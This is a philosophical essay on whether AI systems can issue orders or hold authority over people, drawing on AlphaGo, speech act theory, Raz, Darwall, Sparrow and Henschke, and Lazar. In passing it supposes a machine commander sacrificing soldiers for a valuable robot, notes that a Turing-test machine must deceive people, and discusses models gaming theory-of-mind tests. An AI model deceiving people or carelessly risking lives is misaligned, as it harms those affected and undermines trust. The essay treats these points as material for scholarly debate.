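In the Amazon warehouses that Cheon and Erickson studied, a worker who stops to argue about an instruction may fall below her required rate and risk being disciplined. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber also use software to instruct and penalise drivers. Warehouse workers and drivers have a strong reason to follow the software's instructions, even if they don't trust it and have no view on whether it thinks. These cases are better evidence of de facto command than an afternoon of renaming files, because people's livelihoods depend on complying.

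### The commander and move 37

A warehouse worker can usually guess why the scanner sends her to a particular shelf. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Thomas Simpson considers a commander who can't tell why an AI makes its recommendations. The commander is free to reject them, but Simpson argues that this freedom may mean less than it seems.

His example is a 2016 match of the board game Go between AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. The program calculated the chance of a human playing there as 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion, was judging the match and at first thought the move was bad, but he later said that it had made all the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo won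 the game, and the match by four games to one.

Lee had thought that AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative. He had to respond to the move whether or not he was right.

Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military AI to have it too. Suppose an AI recommends sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry, because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. The AI may have calculated that enemy soldiers are probably not nearby and that a fast tank could reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes its defences. The commander may see none of this reasoning. She can defend a refusal by the usual rules of warfare, but she may give up a decisive advantage, whereas if she accepts and the AI is wrong, she may lose the tank and its crew.

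Simpson says she can judge such a recommendation only by the system's general reliability, because it contradicts the principles she would otherwise use to assess it. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since she could at least keep a separate record of the surprising recommendations. Suppose that in exercises 87 out of 90 ordinary recommendations worked, but only 5 out of 10 surprising ones did. The system's overall record of 92% would be a bad guide to whether she should send the tank. Ten cases are too few to be sure, though, and Simpson points out that training can't reproduce a real enemy, who will also adapt.

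Speed can make the freedom to refuse even less meaningful. Simpson imagines a weapon that has to shoot down 1,000 drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. He doubts that we could fairly hold her responsible for a mistake, and thinks responsibility would lie mainly with the people who authorised the system and regulate its use. He says the same about the commander who follows a surprising recommendation, provided she uses the system as her superiors have directed.

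The commander still differs from someone taking orders. She follows the recommendation because she thinks the system is probably right, as a patient might follow a doctor's advice without understanding it. But Simpson argues that if an AI's recommendation will achieve the mission better and with less risk to her troops and civilians, and her armed force knows this, she has a duty to follow it. An army that enforced this duty would be treating the recommendation much like an order.

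The AlphaGo match doesn't show how often real commanders would defer to a machine. The person who placed the stones had to play the program's moves, and the program had learned from an enormous number of games with fixed rules, while no army can learn from that many wars or count on their rules staying fixed. But the match helps explain why a commander might follow advice that looks wrong to her. Her soldiers would still get their orders from her, though she couldn't tell them why the tank had to go into the town.

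## Whether an order, or the right to give one, needs a mind

In the example of the tank, a human commander passes on the program's advice, so her soldiers know who is sending them into the town. Suppose the army leaves her out and the program messages the tank crew directly: "Enter the town by the north road." The crew may well obey, but it's less clear whether anyone has given them an order, or whether they have a duty to follow it. Both could depend on what goes on inside the program, so someone who assumes that the machine thinks may already be assuming an answer to these questions.

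### What makes words an order

"You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a threat or a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses this sentence to explain what the philosopher J. L. Austin called force, which is how a speaker means her hearers to take her words. Promising, asserting and ordering are speech acts, things that people do by meaning their words in a certain way. Grammar doesn't determine the force, since someone overheard saying "shut the door" may only be finishing the sentence "I intend to shut the door."

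John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, later worked out with Daniel Vanderveken how speech acts differ. A request and a command both aim to get the hearer to do something, but only the person who commands speaks from a position of authority. Without the right authority, some speech acts misfire, meaning they don't happen at all. A passer-by who announces a new name for an ocean liner hasn't named it. Others happen but are defective. A man who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise.

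A lieutenant who orders an advance while privately hoping that nobody obeys has still ordered it, so a speaker can give an order without wanting its result. But the lieutenant does mean the squad to take his words as an order. A man who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep means nothing by it and has promised nothing. A machine that produces the word "advance" might mean it as an order, as the lieutenant does, or might mean nothing by it, like the sleeper.

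On Hobbes's definition, a machine would be like the sleeper if it has no will. The warehouse scanner avoids this problem because its messages express the company's will. Austin also thought that speech acts rely on accepted procedures, and the company set one up by hiring the worker and handing her a scanner whose messages count as instructions. She therefore receives an order from the company.

An army could likewise issue a regulation that messages from the battlefield program count as orders, but that would not settle who ordered this particular advance. When a general tells a lieutenant to use his own judgement, we treat the resulting orders as the lieutenant's. On Hobbes's definition, however, a program without a will cannot give orders of its own.

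Even if the program thinks, this difficulty remains unless it also has a will. Passing a Turing test would be weak evidence of a will, because a machine trained on human writing can type "I want you to advance" whether or not it wants anything.

### The argument that language models can't give orders

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that large language models are like the sleeper. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. For example, in church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer may bring rain, but more probably people pray during droughts, and droughts tend to end in rain. The records fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an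 assumption about causes that doesn't come from the records.

Applied to orders, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models learn only statistical patterns, so they don't understand causes.
2. Beliefs and intentions are states with typical causes and effects, so nobody can understand them without understanding causes.
3. To give an order, a speaker must intend the hearer to act because the hearer recognises that intention.
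4. Nobody can have an intention about someone's recognising an intention without understanding what intentions are.

So language models can't give orders.

Tiehen focuses on assertion but expects the argument to cover every kind of speech act. He imagines a church chatbot that types "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought, just as a human helper would. He says the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond.

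Premise 1 is the weakest. Tiehen assumes Pearl's view but acknowledges that some researchers disagree. Reading the church records is passive, but developers also train many models by having them carry out tasks, such as changing software and running it to see whether it works. That is more like praying on random days and then watching the sky.

Tiehen also leaves premise 3 undefended. Some philosophers hold that a speaker asserts something by expressing a belief, and she might do that without thinking about beliefs. Searle considered a dog that asks to be let out. The dog probably has no view about whether its owner recognizes its intentions, but many people would say it has made a request.

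Language models also do well on tests of understanding other minds. In one test, Alice puts a file in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her, and GPT-4 correctly answers that Alice will look in the original folder. In a study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 answered 93% of the most complicated questions correctly, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to imagine, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen replies that a model can get these answers from how words like "belief" and "want" occur together in text, without understanding the mental states they refer to. This is the gaming problem again, and it is a fair reason not to treat the scores as proof of understanding, though it doesn't show that the models lack it.

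Tiehen wouldn't accept a good typed conversation as proof that a machine can give orders, because his chatbot could respond exactly as the human helper does. His objection no longer applies if we assume that the machine understands other people's minds, but it still applies if we assume only that the machine solves problems. Assuming that the machine is conscious would be irrelevant, since he takes no position on consciousness.

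### Speakers who can answer for what they say

Tiehen describes the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn as arguing that language models can't perform speech acts because they can't form intentions. According to their paper *AI assertion*, however, a system can assert something only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the people it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement applies because assertion is a social practice with rules. If a colleague keeps giving out false information, for example, people stop believing her and hold it against her.

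The paper is about assertion, but a similar requirement would make sense for orders. An officer who carelessly sends a squad into a minefield can lose his command. Engineers can retrain a program or switch it off, but that may no more punish the program than a repair punishes a car. To answer this objection, we would have to assume that the program cares what happens to it, not just that it understands the word "minefield". A machine that passed the Turing test might type that it dreaded being switched off, but that would be poor evidence that it did.

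Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, worries more about the people who receive the messages. An employee gets an order by email and can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. She could treat only messages from known human authors as orders, but then nobody could reliably promise, order or offer a job by email. Or she could treat every such message as a real order, which means giving up the traditional view that a speech act needs a speaker's intention.

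Cousens would give up the traditional view. He suggests that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", a running record of where the conversation stands. In one theory the encyclopedia describes, the score includes a to-do list for each participant, and an instruction adds an item when the hearer accepts it. When the scanner shows "Aisle 14, shelf 3", the shelf goes on the worker's list regardless of what produced the text. So the message can be an order whether or not the machine thinks, and no Turing test is needed.

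Cousens recognises that without the intention requirement, people might also perform speech acts unintentionally. Suppose an officer mutters "advance" in his sleep, and the squad outside his tent accepts it as an order. It would go on their to-do lists, but once they learned he had been asleep, they would probably say he had not given an order. The score seems a better guide to how people should respond to a message than to whether anyone gave an order. Cousens's dilemma is also less severe if a company announces that everything sent from a certain account counts as its instruction, because the employee then needs to know only which account sent the email.

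In *Rethinking Illocutionary Force in the Age of AI*, Marsili (2025) argues that machine utterances meet the requirements of different theories to different degrees, without choosing between them, and that this explains why people feel both that language models perform speech acts and that they don't. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) likewise takes seriously the arguments for and against the view that chatbots can assert things. Tiehen mentions its idea of a "proto-assertion", which resembles an assertion but requires less.

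Marsili's pluralist view seems the most sensible for everyday purposes. A warehouse worker needs to know only that her company backs the message. A soldier on trial for disobedience has more at stake, and a court would have to decide which kind of order the law requires. On this view, a machine satisfies more of the theories if we assume that it understands its words, but passing a Turing test would matter only for theories in which an order depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

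### Raz and the better route

Even if a message is an order, its hearer may have no duty to follow it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. He called his answer the "service conception" because it holds that an authority must serve the people under it. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) sets out this view's two main conditions.

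1. The hearer is likely to act better on reasons she already has if she treats the directives as binding than if she doesn't (Raz's "normal justification thesis").
2. In this matter, it is more important that she acts on the right reasons than that she decides for herself.

If both hold, a directive gives her what Raz calls a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of her other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. For example, a driver who accepts a speed limit stops trying to work out the fastest safe speed for herself.

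Suppose a squad leader has to choose between two routes on 100 occasions. On his own, he picks the safer one 70 times, while the program picks it 90 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 34 times, and the program will be right in 27 of those cases. The leader does better by letting the program's choice replace his own, because he then takes the safer route 90 times. If he overrules it in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell when it is wrong, he takes the safer route only about 80 times.

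Raz's first condition is easy to meet in a warehouse. The worker already has reasons to find the right item, because she has agreed to do the job and wants to be paid. As Sparrow and Henschke (2023) point out in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Amazon's software stores goods wherever that saves time, so workers couldn't find them without the machine. Her own opinion about which shelf to try is nearly worthless, and few people would insist on deciding where to look for a box. The software's authority might still not extend to how much she lifts, since she also has a reason to protect her back.

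The battlefield program might similarly have authority over routes if it found safer ones than the soldiers could. But many people would think a soldier should decide for himself whether to shoot a man who may be surrendering, even if a program would be right slightly more often. In that case Raz's second condition would fail, however good the program's record was.

Neither condition requires whoever or whatever gives the directive to have a mind. If the program chooses the safer route 90 times out of 100, assuming that it is conscious doesn't change that rate. A program that passes a Turing test may talk like a general and still choose terrible routes, so the soldiers would do better to look at its record to judge whether it meets the conditions.

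Raz's account doesn't quite give a mindless machine authority, though. He thought that anyone who exercises authority appeals to a duty to obey, and a program that only displays text may not be making any such appeal. The army could make it on the program's behalf, but then the authority looks like the army's. Raz also thought that people must be able to know that an authority is reliable, and the tank crew may not know this when the program recommends something unprecedented.

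Some critics reply that good guidance isn't enough to give someone authority. According to the publisher's summary of Raz's article, the most common moderate criticism is that a legitimate authority, at least a political one, needs a special bond with the people it governs. Star and Delmas imagine a stranger who has secretly collected very accurate information about you and arrives with an instruction that would change your life. It would be odd if he had authority over you just because he was right. They answer for Raz that you have no good grounds for trusting the stranger, whereas you would have them for trusting a coach you had hired. That explains the case as described, but many people would still deny that he had any right to order you about even if you checked all his information and found it accurate.

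### Darwall's alarm clock

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks the missing element is the right to hold someone to account. If you are standing on a woman's foot, she can demand that you move, and if you refuse, she has grounds for complaint. On Darwall's view, her authority, her valid demand, the reason it gives you and your responsibility to her each involve the others, and none of them can be derived from facts about what is useful. Such demands are possible only between people who are free and rational, and able to recognise each other's claims.

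Darwall tests Raz's account with an alarm clock that plays the recording "You must get out of bed now!" You might be better off if you always treated this as a binding order. But it seems absurd to say that the clock has authority over you, or that you owe it an explanation when you go back to sleep.

Star and Delmas side with Raz. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and the coach orders him out of bed at seven. They think this order binds him because it helps him do what he has reason to do, although nobody need blame him morally for disobeying it. They see no reason why an alarm clock couldn't have authority on the same basis. They suggest that people resist such examples because we rarely know what is best for another adult. If a teacher knew exactly what was best for her student, and the student had good reason to believe this, it would seem much more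 natural to call her an authority.

Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "authority". Star and Delmas use it for anything whose directives a person really ought to follow, which may include an alarm clock. If authority means a right to give orders that others have a duty to follow, Darwall has the stronger argument, because a man who ignores his alarm has been foolish but hasn't failed in a duty to the clock. The warehouse worker still can't ignore her scanner, because she answers to her employer.

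Assuming that a machine thinks affects Darwall's verdict if the assumption makes it a free and rational agent that can answer for itself. The machine would then share the standing that everyone has to demand decent treatment, which is not a right to command. The stranger who walks into the warehouse can demand that the worker not step on his foot, but he can't send her to shelf 9. A machine in the Turing test could complain about an insult or apologise for one, though a typed apology is weak evidence that anything holds itself responsible.

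Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Raz but asks what gives the commander a place in the relationship, as well as the obedient subject. If strangers tell a smoker to stop, she may ask who they think they are, even if she agrees about the health risks, because they are claiming a position above her that they don't have. Adams holds that a command works only if both sides recognise what the commander is trying to do, and that it requires the subject to defer to the commander.

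Deferring makes people vulnerable because they rely on whoever they defer to. Adams mentions neighbours who may have planned their days around the philosopher Immanuel Kant's regular walk. They relied on him, but he hadn't asked them to and needn't have known. Soldiers who follow a program because of its record seem to be in the neighbours' position. A lieutenant, by contrast, knows that his soldiers trust him with their lives, and they know that he knows it.

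If the program understands its situation, this kind of mutual recognition is possible. Adams would still require, among other things, that the authority be trustworthy and that the subject accept it. A Turing test might provide some evidence that a machine could follow what its soldiers expected of it, but it would be a strange test of trustworthiness, since the machine has to deceive people to pass.

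### Soldiers under a machine's direction

Sparrow and Henschke discuss machines that command people in war. The military writer Paul Scharre had compared teams of people and machines to centaurs, which have a human head and a horse's body, because the people would be in charge. Sparrow and Henschke respond that many teams will be more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. In 2023 they thought AI was better at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots were at crossing mud, clearing buildings or loading guns. An army that gave each job to the person or machine that did it better would have machines directing people.

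They think this could happen without anyone appointing a machine as commander. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and it has asked companies about adding an AI "battlefield assistant". Automation bias would make soldiers unlikely to contradict the assistant, which could also draw on drones and sensors they couldn't see. A soldier who did contradict it might put the rest of the squad at risk. Eventually, they argue, the assistant's advice would have the force of orders in the soldiers' minds, and perhaps in the army's rules.

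They argue for letting machines direct soldiers because it could reduce friendly-fire deaths, expose the soldiers to less danger and help an army with a just cause win. They then consider several objections.

One worry is that a machine wouldn't care about the people it commanded and might, for instance, sacrifice them to clear the way for a valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke separate the fear that machines will waste lives from the belief that machines shouldn't risk human lives at all. A record of wasting fewer lives than human officers do could remove that fear, whether or not the machine cared about anybody.

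The belief that machines shouldn't risk lives at all can draw on Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our purposes. We have to respect their ability to choose freely, and it is hard to see how a machine could do this. Sparrow and Henschke also give a version based on republicanism, the political tradition that defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. On this view, power isn't arbitrary if it comes from a process of giving and weighing reasons that follows the interests of those subject to it. A machine that can't take part in such a process would seem to have arbitrary power over its soldiers.

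They see merit in both objections but reply that human command raises the same problems. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their officers' power over them is arguably arbitrary too. Out of military necessity, a good officer sometimes gives orders that he couldn't justify to his soldiers as serving their own interests. They conclude that machine command "does not look that distinct" ethically from command in general.

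This reply works better against the republican objection than against the Kantian one. An army limits an officer's arbitrary power through rules, inquiries and courts martial, and it could subject a program's orders to the same review. Whether soldiers can challenge an order would then depend more on the army than on whether the program has a mind. But an officer who sends soldiers to their deaths can still regard them as people whose lives matter, and the Kantian objection is that a machine can't. Soldiers who enlisted expecting human officers also may not have consented to take orders from a program.

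If the machine can recognise soldiers as people and give them honest reasons, both objections apply to it no more than they do to a human officer. A Turing test could show that the machine gives plausible reasons when asked, but it couldn't easily show that the machine gave the order for those reasons or that it respected anyone.

Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. They say that people are valuable in a way that machines are not, and that putting a machine in command seems to express that machines are more important, or at least better. But putting someone in command doesn't usually express that they are more important or better. A harbour master can tell a ship's captain where to moor without anyone supposing that his life is worth more than hers. If the intuition depends on a machine's lack of value,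 assuming that the machine matters morally would weaken it, but assuming only that it solves problems or understands language would not.

They admit that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends partly on where one draws the team's boundary. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands that AI, the larger unit is a centaur. They also warn that an army can't easily forbid machines to command people while still using autonomous weapons. If it is wrong to let a machine tell people what to do, they find it hard to see how it could be right to let one kill people.

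In separate work on whether machines could be persons, Sparrow argues that conversation can't show that a machine is the kind of speaker who can make a serious claim. A serious claim carries the speaker's own authority, and people distinguish it from a joke or a passing remark partly by the speaker's tone, expression and bearing. He thinks machines would need a much richer range of relationships than the original Turing test involves to become persons, including ones in which grief and remorse make sense.

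Sparrow's argument could apply to a commander who says, "I'm sorry, but I have to send you." Those words mean something from an officer who may lie awake over them, and it isn't clear that they mean the same from a program. People do take written orders seriously from officers they have never met, but Sparrow could answer that they know what sort of being an officer is. If we assume that the machine can feel remorse, we have granted much of what he thinks a Turing test leaves out.

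### Power without a mind

The political philosopher Seth Lazar asks about power before rights. The title of *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) refers to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by affecting what they may know, what they may have and what options they have. For example, a lender can have software disable a borrower's car as soon as she misses a payment, which gives the lender more power over her than it had when collecting a debt was slow and uncertain.

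In that example the software is only a tool. Lazar thinks a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. Its owners might lack that control, for instance, because its behaviour comes from its own learning and is too fast or extensive for them to manage. He says the system need not be conscious or a moral agent, and he considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems with power over their users. He seems too quick to treat chatbots as outside another agent's control, since their developers can usually change or withdraw them, even if nobody supervises each conversation.

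By this standard, the power in the warehouse belongs mainly to the company, which can change the routes and the required rate. The battlefield program would have more power of its own if it gave orders faster than any officer could check them. Whether either program thinks matters here only if it affects who can control the program. A Turing test doesn't measure this kind of power, and the program that disables the car would quickly fail one.

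Having power does not imply having a right to it. Lazar holds that power over people needs a justification even when it does good, because it can threaten their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves. He asks what the power is for, how it works and who holds it. For COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, Apple and Google chose a design that protected privacy more but helped human contact tracers less. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to public health authorities.

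His question about who holds power fills a gap in Raz's account. Even if the battlefield program chose the safer route every time, it would still matter whether the army had the authority to put it in charge, whether soldiers could find out why it had sent them somewhere, and whether anyone could remove it for repeated mistakes. Answering these questions does not require deciding whether the program understands its orders.

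### Who answers for the order

Sparrow and Henschke imagine parents whose child has died after a machine sent him into battle, and who want to know whom to blame. Philosophers still disagree about when, if ever, a machine could be morally responsible. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible, even if the moral question remains open.

That may satisfy a court but not the parents. A general who approved the program two years earlier may have known nothing about the hill where their son died. They can blame the general for choosing the program, but the general is harder to hold responsible for the order itself than a lieutenant who had looked at the hill and said "go" would be.

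*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a related problem in ordinary conversation. A promise or an order creates commitments and rights between a particular speaker and a particular hearer. Most researchers on the subject fill the gap that a chatbot leaves by having its owner stand in for it. The paper treats the gap as one between particular speakers, so naming an owner may not be enough. A soldier who asks his lieutenant why he has to take the hill is asking the person who gave him the order, and he can't do that if all he has is a general's name on a form.

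If we assume that a program understands what it is doing and can be held to account, a soldier under its command may have someone to ask about an order, and his parents may have someone to blame, though a general who put it in command would share the blame. A program that passed the Turing test could give the parents a moving explanation of its decision whether or not it was sorry, and they would still want to know who had put it in charge of their son.
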